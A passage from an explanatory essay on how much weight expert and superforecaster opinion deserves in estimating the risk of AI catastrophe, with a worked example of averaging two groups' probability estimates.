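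### How much weight opinion deserves

Expert judgement is most reliable where experts make many predictions and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has had that kind of practice with machines that surpass human intellect. AI researchers know how the systems work, but they have no special training in predicting wars, laws or economies. Superforecasters have a good record of predicting world events months or a few years ahead, but they did worse than AI experts on questions about AI.

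AI may soon help with forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. This casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting. But Alexander says researchers still have to find out how far this success extends to less ordinary questions, and questions about an unprecedented catastrophe are among the least ordinary.

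Someone with no firm view could average the estimates of the two groups in the institute's exchange. Giving the sceptics nine times as much weight as the concerned group produces 0.9 × 0.12 percent plus 0.1 × 20 percent, or about 2.1 percent, nearly all of it from the concerned group's estimate. To bring the average down to the sceptics' own figure of about 1 in 800, a person would have to be almost certain that the concerned experts are wrong, and nobody's forecasting record supports that much confidence. Averaging is still no substitute for judging the arguments, because anyone can raise an average by giving a high enough estimate.
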